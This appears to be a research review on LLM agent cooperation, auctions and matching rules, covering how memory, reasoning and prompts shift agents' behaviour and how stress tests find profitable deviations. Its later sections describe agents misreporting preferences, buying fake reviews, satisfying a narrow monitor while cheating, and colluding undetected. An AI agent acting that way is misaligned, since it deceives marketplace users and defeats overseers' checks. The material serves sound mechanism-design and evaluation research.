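The sellers in Yang and colleagues' market stayed honest or went back to lying depending on whether their software kept a note in the prompt. A note like this is part of an agent's scaffolding, the software and instructions around a model. Scaffolding also includes the agent's record of past events, its tools, its role and goal, and how much it may reason before acting.

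A deployer can change the scaffolding without retraining the model because software writes a new prompt for every decision, and the model can use only what that prompt contains. For example, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of three agents into a survival game. At each step, the prompt gives an agent the rules, its surroundings, its legal actions, its last eight observations and actions, its teammates' messages, and its own private notes. The model returns one action and, optionally, reasoning, a message and new notes.

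A company that runs every agent in a team can set the scaffolding for all of them. The operator of an open marketplace can choose which records and rules to send to agents, but each owner decides what its own agent stores and how it reasons.

### How much history the agent sees

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a little history usually helps cooperation, but a longer history often harms it. One might expect longer memories to help, since agents can't reward cooperation or punish defection without a record of it. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, having copies of the same model play the four social dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues used, for up to 500 rounds. They told the models that another round would follow with a probability of 99%, and instructed them to maximize their total payoff in the long run. They showed the models between 0 and 80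 past rounds and ran each setting three times.

Without history, the models cooperated in 3% to 82% of their prisoner's dilemma decisions. When they could see the previous round, every model cooperated at least 99% of the time. The table shows how cooperation rates changed when the visible history grew from two rounds to 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
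|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
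| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

The payoffs do not explain these declines. A player who sees 80 past rounds can ignore 78 of them, so any cooperative equilibrium that works with two rounds of history also works with 80.

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations as declining, including Mistral's trust game, where cooperation barely changed. Some of the averages are also unreliable. With 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% in the traveler's dilemma with a standard deviation of 47 points, so one run probably ended near full cooperation and the other two near none. But cooperation fell so much in several other settings that chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

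### Why a long record can lock in defection

Liu and colleagues propose that models defect in response to the growing list of past defections, each of which stays visible in the prompt for many rounds. To test this, they kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds but replaced all but the last two with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation rose from 7% to 97% for Llama 3.3, from 2% to 88% for Llama 4 Scout and from 10% to 84% for Gemma. GPT-OSS-20B reached only 36% and Mistral 45%. Since the number of rounds stayed the same, the length of the history alone cannot explain the collapse in cooperation.

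The invented rounds had an effect beyond removing past defections from the record. Llama 3.3 cooperated 51% of the time when it saw only two real rounds, compared with 97% when 78 friendly rounds preceded them. An agent has good reason to trust a partner who has apparently cooperated 78 times and to distrust one who keeps defecting, so the distrust that a long record produces may be realistic. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and two realistic agents can stay there indefinitely, whereas a short memory gives them a chance to start cooperating again.

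The researchers also counted words in more than 378,000 reasoning traces. As the history grew, cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, while defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. The researchers conclude that long histories weaken forward-looking intentions. The word counts are weak evidence about the cause, because agents that have stopped cooperating will probably write less about cooperation, whatever made them stop.

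They then trained Mistral on reasoning about future rounds. With 80 rounds of history, the retrained model cooperated at least 96% of the time in all four games, although the training examples came only from the public goods game. But 98% of that reasoning ended in a decision to cooperate, so the training may have only taught Mistral to cooperate. Playing it against a script that always defects would show whether it had learned to think ahead or to cooperate regardless of what the other player does.

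A short memory can also hurt an agent whose partner has a long one. When two copies of Llama 4 Scout played the trust game, one seeing two rounds of history and the other 80, the first cooperated 32% of the time and the second 4%. A player who cooperates alone gets 0 or 2 points, depending on its role, instead of the 4 points from mutual defection. An owner therefore has little reason to shorten its own agent's memory unless the others do the same. A marketplace operator cannot force owners to do this, because an agent's software can keep its own log of whatever the marketplace stops showing.

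### Memory when agents share a goal

Agents that want the same outcome have no reason to punish each other, so memory would have to help them in some other way. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers problem from computer science. Five agents sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same time, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

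Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of 30 runs when they acted simultaneously without messages or memory. The rate was 85% when they saw the last three steps, 90% when they saw the last five, and 80% when they saw three steps and exchanged one round of messages. Each memory condition had only 20 runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The test is also unfavorable to memory because agents can deadlock on the first move, when they have no history to use.

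Tessera and colleagues removed one part of the scaffolding at a time from two models. The table shows the share of the maximum reward for coordinated tasks that the teams earned on the hardest setting.

| Scaffolding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| No messages | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| No scratchpad | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning at its minimum (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7% | 5.5% |

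Losing messages hurt performance most, probably because many tasks required teammates to act in the same step or shortly after one another. The scratchpad seems to have helped only Gemini, plausibly because about two thirds of Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan. Only a third of Gemma's did, and most of what Gemma wrote repeated information that the next prompt would include. This explanation is based on only two models, with ten runs for Gemini and 20 for Gemma. Both models also still saw their last eight steps, so the comparison measures the value of keeping notes, not of a longer history.

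### Whether the agent reasons before acting

Reasoning helped both models in the survival game, but the best-known findings on social dilemmas, such as the free-riding in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, suggest the opposite. Liu and colleagues report that Li and Shirado's 2025 paper, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, also found that reasoning models can cooperate less than others.

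This contrast was soon out of date, since the recent models in Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games defected whether or not they reasoned. A designer who decided in 2025 to admit only agents that do not reason would not have increased cooperation in those games a year later.

Liu and colleagues also compared each model with and without reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, their published cooperation rates are higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, lower in four and equal in seven. They highlight Llama 3.3 in the trust game, which cooperated 7% of the time with reasoning and 100% without it, but this is the largest gap in the data. Gemma showed the opposite pattern in the public goods game, where it contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

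Some of the results without reasoning look suspicious. In the public goods game, Gemma never contributed when shown two or five past rounds, but it contributed 79% of the time when shown three, close to its 71% rate with reasoning. Several other models show a similar jump at three rounds. The researchers may have run the three-round condition with the reasoning prompt by mistake, although this would not affect the comparison at 80 rounds.

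Differences in payoffs explain part of the disagreement between studies about how reasoning affects cooperation. Reasoning helps an agent work out which action earns it a higher payoff, and that action is cooperating in the survival game but defecting in a one-round social dilemma. The payoffs don't explain why reasoning often lowered cooperation in the repeated games, where steady cooperation can be an equilibrium.

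### Plans, roles and rules in the prompt

A paragraph of instructions can greatly reduce deadlock in the dining philosophers problem. Hasan and BusiReddyGari reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate from 90% to 5% by asking it to predict its neighbors' moves before acting. The rate fell to 0% when they told the agents to wait sometimes instead of always grabbing a fork, and also when they had even-numbered agents take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left. They ran each new prompt 20 times.

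Only the numbering rule comes with a proof that it prevents deadlock. In a deadlock, either all five agents hold just their left fork or all five hold just their right. An even-numbered agent that follows the rule takes its right fork first, so it never holds only its left, and an odd-numbered agent likewise never holds only its right. The agents therefore cannot deadlock as long as they all follow the rule, whatever model they run on.

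Asking agents to predict each other's moves offers no such protection, because five identical agents may make the same prediction and all wait or all grab. Agents that chose legal actions at random deadlocked in 13% of runs, less often than any of the five language models with the default prompt. A more capable model may also think about its neighbors without being asked, which would make the instruction unnecessary.

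Information about the task can matter just as much. In the survival game, Gemma earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when the prompt explained the basic game but not the rules for working together. It earned 8.8% when the prompt also gave those rules and indicated which targets needed several agents.

Assigning a role can also change what an agent is able to do. On the hardest setting, an agent always succeeds at tasks in its own specialty but has only a 10% chance at tasks reserved for another. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models earned 5.0% of the coordination reward with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6% after all three changed roles and Gemini became the miner. These results do not show what would happen if an agent were called a miner without a change in its abilities.

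### When components interact

Two components interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: tools, memory, and three instructions (to plan, to reason in a set format, and to review each step). It gave a single agent factual questions and math problems, so the results are not evidence about cooperation, but researchers could use the same design to look for interactions in games.

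On the factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.233 with tools alone, averaged over ten runs. Adding the reasoning instructions lowered this to 0.215, and adding the review instructions instead lowered it to 0.193. If these losses simply added up, the score with both would be

0.233 − 0.018 − 0.040 = 0.175

The actual score was 0.220, so the interaction added 0.045. The same calculation for a single run gives 0.126, which suggests that estimates from a few runs can greatly exaggerate an interaction. Across all 32 combinations, a model that added up the components' separate effects accounted for 92% of the variation in scores.

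The best set of components differed between tasks, and adding more sometimes lowered the score. On the factual questions, tools alone scored 32% higher than all five components together, while tools, reasoning and review together did best on the math problems. The planning instructions lowered the score on average in both tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations tested on the factual questions all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the added instructions made almost no difference.

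The memory experiments show a clearer interaction. In the trust game, extending the history from two rounds to 80 lowered Llama 3.3's cooperation by 44 points with reasoning and not at all without it. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 85 points with reasoning and 89 without. Switching off reasoning would therefore have prevented the drop in Llama 3.3 but not in GPT-OSS-120B. However, in the condition without reasoning, models were only told to output their action directly, and GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI trained to reason, may have reasoned anyway.

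### What a later model will still need

Scaffolding that changes what an agent can know or do is more likely to matter for later models than scaffolding that only influences its style. No model, however capable, can reciprocate a move it has no record of or use a tool it does not have. But access alone is not enough, since Gemma never contributed in the public goods game when it saw one past round but contributed 74% of the time when it saw two.

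Instructions to plan, review one's work or ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way are less likely to keep their effect, because a later model may do these things unprompted or ignore the instructions. The reasoning budget is harder to classify because it affects how a model approaches a problem but also lets the model work out things it would otherwise miss. When Tessera and colleagues reduced the budget for Gemini 3.1 Pro, its coordination score in the survival game fell by nearly half.

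A marketplace operator can provide much of the useful access itself by publishing coordination rules, numbering the agents and keeping a shared record.

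## Auctions and matching rules with a simple best strategy

Publishing a rule helps agents most when the rule leaves them little to work out. Under some auction and matching rules, which economists call strategy-proof, an agent can do no better than to report its true preferences, whatever the other agents report. It therefore needs to know nothing about them.

### Bidding what the item is worth

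In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is 7. A truthful bid of 10 wins at a price of 7 and earns 3. A bid of 6 loses and earns nothing. Bids of 8 or 20 also earn 3, because the price is still 7, and no bid earns more. The table also covers two other rival bids.

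| Bidder's own bid | Rival bids 7 | Rival bids 9 | Rival bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (truthful) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid. If an item is worth 10 to a bidder, bidding below 10 never lowers the price the bidder pays, but it can lose an item worth buying. Bidding above 10 only adds wins at prices above 10. The truthful bid of 10 is therefore never worse than any other. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, a truthful bid earns nothing even if it wins, and the best bid depends on what the rivals will do.

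A bidder in a second-price auction can see that bidding truthfully is safe only by comparing its options separately for every possible rival bid. A bidder that does not may notice only that a truthful bid of 10 could earn nothing, while a bid of 8 could win the item at a price near zero. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, under which a rule is called obviously strategy-proof. A rule meets this standard if, wherever an agent could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst outcome of keeping to it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing.

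An ascending clock auction meets this standard. The price rises in small steps, bidders decide at each step whether to stay, and the last one left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. A bidder who values the item at 10 gets nothing if it leaves at 7, and it can do no worse by staying and planning to leave at 10. The winner and the price are the same as in the second-price auction, apart from rounding to the step size.

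### What to expect from more capable bidders

Under a strategy-proof rule, every agent that wants the highest payoff and can see how to get it should report truthfully, because misreporting can lower its payoff but never raise it. More capable models should therefore misreport less. Repeated games don't give a single prediction like this, since equally capable agents may settle on cooperation or on defection. However, the strategy-proof guarantee covers only agents that act alone. Two bidders with values of 10 and 7 could agree that the second will bid 0, and capable agents may be better at arranging this.

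An agent can bid truthfully by simply repeating the value in its prompt, so truthful bids alone don't show that it is responding to incentives. To show that, researchers also need to test the agent under a rule where the truth is not the best report, and compare the results.

### Two models in the same auction

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two Llama models. Three bidders competed for one item, with values such as 40, 65 and 90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. The winning bid exactly equaled the winner's value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The bidder with the highest value won every auction with both models.

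Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a rule's incentive guarantee does not automatically carry over to language models' behavior. The contrast is smaller than it looks from the counts, because a bid of 89 counted as a failure just as a bid of 75 did. Llama 3.1's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged about 1 below the true value. If the runner-up bid about 65, all of these bids won at the same price, so the errors cost the winner nothing.

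Scout's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. It bid 90 every time, so the winner's value never changed and the 30 trials were essentially one auction repeated. Scout may have understood the rule, or it may have just repeated the number it was given. A first-price auction with the same values would show whether it understood, because a bidder that understands the rules should bid less there.

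The same two models also bargained over two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued one good twice as highly as the other good, and the two agents preferred different goods. Giving each agent all of its preferred good was worth 400 points in total, while splitting both goods evenly was worth 300, or 75% of the maximum. Over 30 negotiations per condition, agreements averaged between 75% and 84% of the maximum. The models did little better than an even split when they had to find the gains themselves, whereas the auction gave the item to the right bidder even when the bids were imprecise.

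### Why older models bid too little

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared sealed bids with an ascending clock. Three bidders had values between $0 and $49, and the basic sealed-bid condition has 150 bids per model. The table shows how far the average bid or exit price was from the true value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
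| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models underbid on average, whereas people in such experiments tend to overbid. Claude's average makes it look more accurate than it was, because its high and low bids partly cancel out. Its sealed bids were about $2 above or below the true value on average.

Every model bid closer to its true value in the clock auction. For GPT-4o and Gemma, the gains are far too large to be explained by which bidders were measured. The auction ends before the winner drops out, so only the losers' limits are observed, and losers have lower values and less room to underbid. But with three bidders, the losers' values average about $18, compared with $24.50 for all bidders. The clock auction does take longer, since the price rose 50 cents at a time and a bidder with a value of $40 might have to answer 80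 questions.

GPT-4o's bids under other payment rules help explain the errors. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the value in a first-price auction, the full value in a second-price auction, and twice the value in a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. GPT-4o bid 82%, 88% and 88% of its value in these auctions, respectively. Its plan was to bid just under its value to keep a profit margin. This is sensible when winners pay their own bids, but the plan hardly changed when the payment rule did.

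One explanation in the prompt described what happens if the bidder wins or loses and pointed out that its bid decides whether it wins, not what it pays. This reduced the average size of the four models' errors from $3.20 to $1.29. A shorter statement of the same fact reduced it to $1.95. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level after correction for all 20 prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried, so the exact gains are uncertain. The models may also have followed the hint without understanding it. Researchers could test this by putting the same sentence into a first-price auction, where it is false and a model that understood the payment rule would ignore it.

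Other instructions made the bids less accurate. Asking models to think about what their rivals would bid raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse raised it from $3.20 to $4.71. Truthful bidding is best for risk-averse bidders too, so an owner who tells an agent to be careful may only make it lose items worth buying.

### Newer models and a change of wording

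Newer models behaved much as theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their bids in the standard sealed auction differed from the true value by an average of 3 cents. GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 often wrote out a proof that truthful bidding is best.

A new description of the same rule misled one of the strongest models. Bidders read that the highest bid by anyone else would be their "price to win", and that they would pay this price if they bid more. Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models still bid truthfully, and the older models made about the same errors as before.

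Sonnet 5 had mistaken the auction for a first-price one and correctly derived the equilibrium bid for that format, two thirds of one's value. With an average value of $24.50, this mistake produces an average error of about $8.20, so Sonnet 5 must have made it almost every time. Because a model that knows more auction theory can also apply the wrong part of it, operators need to test the description of a strategy-proof rule on each new model, even when older models had no trouble with it.

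### Deferred acceptance

Matching rules assign people to places, such as students to schools, without prices. Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, every student submits a ranked list of schools, and the procedure first proposes each student to their top choice. Each school provisionally holds the student with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who move on to their next choice. If a student with higher priority is proposed later, the school drops the one it holds. The procedure ends when no school rejects anyone.

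Under deferred acceptance, students can safely list their real favorite school first, because if it rejects them, they can still displace a student with lower priority at their second choice. Under the Boston rule, schools fill places permanently in each round, so the second choice might already be full.

Deferred acceptance can still leave students wanting to swap places. Suppose three schools have one place each.

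| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | East | West | South |
| Ben | West | East | South |
| Cleo | West | East | South |

West's priority order is Ann, Cleo, Ben, and East's is Ben, Ann, Cleo. Ann first proposes to East, while Ben and Cleo propose to West, which rejects Ben. Ben then proposes to East and displaces Ann. Ann proposes to West and displaces Cleo, who ends up at South. Ann and Ben now each hold the other's first choice. If they swapped, both would gain and Cleo would still be at South, but she could fairly object, because she prefers West to South and has higher priority at West than Ben. The original result is stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to their current matches, but it is inefficient for the students.

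Two more complex rules produce the swap. Top trading cycles lets students trade their priorities, so Ann gives West to Ben in return for East. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance reruns the procedure without proposals such as Cleo's to West, which displaced Ben but did not get her a place. Of the two rules, only top trading cycles is strategy-proof for the students.

### Simple rules can beat more efficient ones

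Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five matching rules with GPT-5.2 (reasoning switched off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five applicants competed for five places and knew everyone's preferences. The researchers used five sets of preferences and three stories (jobs, high schools and nurseries), and ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, model, preferences and story.

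Deferred acceptance gave a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the figure never exceeded 60%. For the two sets of preferences that can be compared with an earlier experiment on people, the models submitted truthful lists 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, the figures were 87% for the models and about 70% for people.

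The prompt gave each agent its true ranking, so an agent that merely copied it would count as truthful. But copying cannot fully explain the high rate of truth-telling, because the same models often misreported under the Boston rule, where a false list can get an agent a better match. This contrast is better evidence that incentives matter than the high rate alone.

Top trading cycles performed worse than expected for a rule that never rewards lying. Gemini was truthful in roughly 70% to 90% of cases, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which can reward lying. GPT-5.2 was truthful more often under top trading cycles. In the job market, top trading cycles sometimes produced an efficient match in fewer than half of the trials, although truthful lists would always have produced one.

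The two complex rules usually did better than deferred acceptance where students could gain from a swap. With two other sets of preferences, all three rules would have been efficient if everyone had told the truth, but misreports made the complex rules do worse than deferred acceptance. Under the simplest rule, students pick in random order from whatever remains. They submitted truthful lists at least 99% of the time, and the results were almost always efficient, though often unstable because the rule ignores priorities. This pattern fits Tewolde's conjecture that agents do better under rules they can easily read.

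The misreporting depended partly on the setting described in the prompt. GPT-5.2 misreported more when the prompt described job seekers and companies than when it described schools or nurseries, although the preferences and rules were the same.

For certain school priorities, a series of yes-or-no questions can make deferred acceptance obviously strategy-proof. Zhu and colleagues tried this with their four older models, asking a student whether a given school was its favorite among those left. Claude answered wrongly in 16 of 194 decisions and Gemma in 3 of 210, while the other two made no errors. When the models submitted full lists instead, they put 1% to 8% of school pairs in the wrong order. These error rates count different things, so comparing them can't show whether the questions helped. With full lists, explaining that a rejection only redirects an application cut the average error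 from 4.2% to 0.2%.

### Misunderstood or unsound

An agent that misreports under a strategy-proof rule may not have understood the rule, and a later model probably will. Or the rule may be unsound for such agents because they want something the theory leaves out. For example, in a second-price auction, a bidder that values an item at 5 but wants its rival to pay more has a reason to bid 9 if it expects the rival to bid 10. An agent may also bid below its value because it suspects the auctioneer of inventing a second bid just below its own. Greater capability would not remove either motive.

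In the second-price auction, the evidence suggests that agents bid badly because they misunderstood the rules. GPT-4o barely reacted to the payment rule, and newer models bid truthfully unless the description confused them. The cause is less clear in the matching experiments, where Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether their agents misunderstood the complex rules or reasoned too strategically about them. Under top trading cycles, a more capable agent should stop making either mistake, because submitting a false list can never help it. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, a more capable agent might instead learn which false lists do help. Repeating the trials with GPT-5.2's reasoning switched on would be an easy first test.

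A fuller experiment would test whether agents understand the auction before they bid. It would show them several invented sets of bids and ask who would win, what the winner would pay and how much the winner would gain. Half of the agents would also get a calculator that returns these results for any bids they enter. If only the agents without the calculator misreport, the cause was probably misunderstanding. If agents that answer every question correctly still misreport, researchers could replace their rivals with a randomly drawn price. Agents that then bid truthfully probably misreported earlier for a reason that involved their rivals.

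The experiment should also include an unfamiliar rule, because some of Hoshino and colleagues' agents named the matching rule and its best strategy without any hint in the prompt. Suppose a software seller with unlimited copies offers one to each of two bidders. Each bidder's price is half the other's bid plus 5, and the bidder buys if its own bid is at least that high. A bidder's own bid never changes its price, so bidding its true value is again the best strategy. A model that bids truthfully here, but bids below its value when buyers pay their own bids, is responding to the incentives and not just repeating a textbook answer.

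## Institutions that work only while agents are weak strategists

A bidder in a second-price auction cannot gain by lying, however clever it is. Other institutions reward some false reports or broken promises, but they can look just as good in an experiment if none of the tested agents finds a profitable deviation, a change of strategy that would earn that agent more. Their results get worse once agents discover the deviation.

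### How much one player could gain

Researchers can look for this weakness by calculating the most that any player could gain by changing its strategy alone. Let u_i(s) be player i's expected payoff when everyone follows the strategies s recorded in the experiment. The most that player i could gain is

max u_i(s_i′, s_−i) − u_i(s)

where s_i′ is any strategy player i could use and s_−i stands for the other players' strategies, which stay as they were. The largest of these gains is the exploitability of the recorded play. It is zero exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium.

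In the one-round prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, a player who cooperates with probability p expects 2q + 1 − p points if its partner cooperates with probability q. Always defecting would earn 2q + 1, so the player could gain p points by switching. Exploitability measures this possible gain, so it is half a point when both players cooperate half the time and 1 point when both always cooperate. Under the contract that makes a lone defector pay 2 points, mutual cooperation has an exploitability of zero, because a player who defects gets 1 point instead of 2. When both players always cooperate, the cooperation rate is 100% with or without the contract, so it doesn't reveal whether either player could gain by defecting.

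An outcome can have zero exploitability and still be bad, as in mutual defection. High exploitability does not prove that an institution will fail, either. The zero-intelligence traders missed many profitable offers, but markets of human traders, who did look for profit, were slightly more efficient than theirs. A designer also needs to know what happens to the other players once somebody takes the available gain.

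### The Boston school-choice rule

From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned children to public schools by a rule that sometimes rewarded families for misreporting their preferences. Families ranked the schools, and the first round considered only first choices. Each school gave its places to the applicants with the highest priority, and these places were final. The next round considered the second choices of the remaining students, and so on. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) point out in *School Choice* that students could lose a high priority at a school by not ranking it first.

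Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. A gives priority to student 1, then 2, then 3, and B gives student 2 priority over student 3.

| Student | True ranking | Seat if everyone is truthful | Seat if student 2 lists B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | A |
| 2 | A, B, C | C | B |
| 3 | B, A, C | B | C |

If everyone is truthful, students 1 and 2 both apply to A in the first round, and student 1 gets the seat. Student 3 gets B in the same round, so B is already full when student 2 applies there in the second round. Student 2 ends up at C despite having priority over student 3 at B. If student 2 lists B first instead, it competes with student 3 in the first round and wins. Student 3 then finds A full and gets C.

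Suppose a student gets 2 points for a seat at their true first choice, 1 for their second and 0 for their third. Student 2 then gains 1 point by misreporting. No other student could gain by changing a truthful list, so the exploitability of truthful reporting is 1 point. The misreport lowers the students' total from 4 points to 3, but it also gives student 2 the seat that its priority at B should have secured. Whether the outcome is worse therefore depends on whether the designer cares more about satisfying students' preferences or respecting priorities. After the misreport, no student can gain by changing their list.

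Such rules are often judged by how many students get the school they listed first. That measure would miss the change, because two of the three students do so whether or not student 2 tells the truth. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) found in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* that between 77% and 86% of Boston students at the three main entry grades got their stated first choice in 2001–02. They warn against taking this to mean that families were satisfied, because some had listed a school they could get instead of the one they wanted.

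The district's guide advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance at their "first choice". A parents' group recommended either listing an undersubscribed school first or following a popular first choice with a safe second one. The Lyndon, a popular elementary school, would have no places left by the time second choices were considered, and 151 families listed it first while only 45 listed it second.

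Other families seem not to have understood this. The Timilty middle school had 263 places and 618 families listed it first, yet another 536 wasted their second choice on it. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found many unassigned students who could have got into a school on their list by ranking the schools differently. Together these patterns suggest that skilled and unskilled strategists were competing for the same places, though neither pattern reveals any family's true preferences.

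Pathak and Sönmez (2008) show in *Leveling the Playing Field* that, with this mixture, students who always report truthfully lose priority in equilibrium to those who strategize. The strategic students do at least as well in their best equilibrium under the Boston rule as under deferred acceptance, the strategy-proof rule that replaced it. In the example, student 2 gets seat B under deferred acceptance by reporting truthfully.

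The division between truthful and strategic students is less clear when schools put many students in the same priority class. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that many truthful students may prefer the Boston rule in this case, and many strategic ones may prefer deferred acceptance. So a student's gain from misreporting under one rule does not determine which rule is better for that student.

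*Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) lists college admissions in China and public schools in Charlotte, Beijing and Barcelona among the many uses of the Boston rule and its variants. The paper also studies what happens when students repeatedly adjust their reports to do as well as they can. In the three-student example, this process ends after one adjustment, when student 2 puts B first. Language models can already find such tricks, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often misreported under the Boston rule in the matching experiments of the previous section.

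### Faked ratings, believed promises and narrow monitors

Agents can exploit a marketplace's ratings in a similar way. Suppose buyers pay 10 points for a research report, but only from sellers with 20 good reviews. A careful report costs the seller 6 points in computing, and a careless one costs 1. An honest seller earns 4 points a sale, or 120 over 30 sales. A dishonest seller buys 20 fake reviews for 2 points each and makes 30 careless sales before real reviews ruin its record. It earns 30 × 9 − 40 = 230 points, then starts again under a new name.

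If no agent in an experiment thought of buying reviews, the market would look healthy even though a seller could gain 110 points by buying them. Asking sellers to write honest reviews would leave that gain in place. Requiring a deposit of more than 110 points, which a seller forfeits when its record collapses, would remove the gain, provided that sellers cannot recover the deposit by changing names before the collapse.

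Promises also sometimes work only because nobody has tried to break them yet. Exploitability is still 1 point when two players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma promise to cooperate and keep their word, but it is zero when players in a two-player stag hunt promise to hunt stag and do so.

A monitor that checks only one signal encourages agents to satisfy that signal and cheat elsewhere. If the marketplace checks only whether reports arrive on time, a seller can submit a careless report on time. The chance of detecting the carelessness is then zero, so no fine meets the deterrence condition.

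Exploitability can also miss deviations that need two agents. In the Cournot market described earlier, two firms could keep prices high without raising the experiment's collusion score. Competition is an equilibrium, so neither firm could gain by moving away from it alone. To detect this weakness, researchers have to calculate how much pairs of agents could gain by deviating together.

### Computing the best reply

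The simplest stress test freezes all agents but one and replaces that one with a program that plays the best response to the others. The researcher records how the frozen agents react to each history of play and computes the most profitable reply. The researcher then plays that reply against the agents, because a model may react differently to a history that never came up in the recordings.

Two opponents with the same cooperation rate can give different results in this test. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and both sides cooperate throughout for 20 points each. If the opponent uses tit-for-tat, the best responder cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, for 21 points. If the opponent always cooperates, the best responder defects in every round and earns 30. The original experiment would show 100% cooperation in both cases, but the best responder gains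 1 point over the agent against tit-for-tat and 10 against the opponent that always cooperates.

This calculation becomes impractical when agents exchange free text, because nobody can list every possible message. Researchers can then search for a profitable strategy with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward behavior that earned it more points.

### Training an agent to win

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained agents this way, including in a repeated game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players privately receive different hands from rock-paper-scissors. They split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then states how many coins it wants. If the demands total more than ten, the software divides the coins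 in proportion to them. The hands and demands become public before the next round.

The best joint plan is to give all ten coins to whoever values them more. That player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, so each averages 50 over time. If both always demand everything, each gets five coins. These are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

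The researchers trained several versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Greedy agents learned from their own points alone, and cooperative agents learned from the sum of both players' points. A third kind was trained with Advantage Alignment. After rounds that went well for the agent, the method reinforces actions that help the partner, and after rounds that went badly it does the opposite. The table shows average points per round.

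| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy and cooperative | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

When a greedy agent replaced one of two cooperative agents, it gained only 0.7 points, but its partner lost 32.4. Even a perfect cheat could average at most 55 points, by getting all ten coins in every round. The possible gain from cheating in this game is therefore small, while the harm to the other player can be very large. A stress test should report both figures because they measure how strong the temptation to cheat is and how much harm cheating would do.

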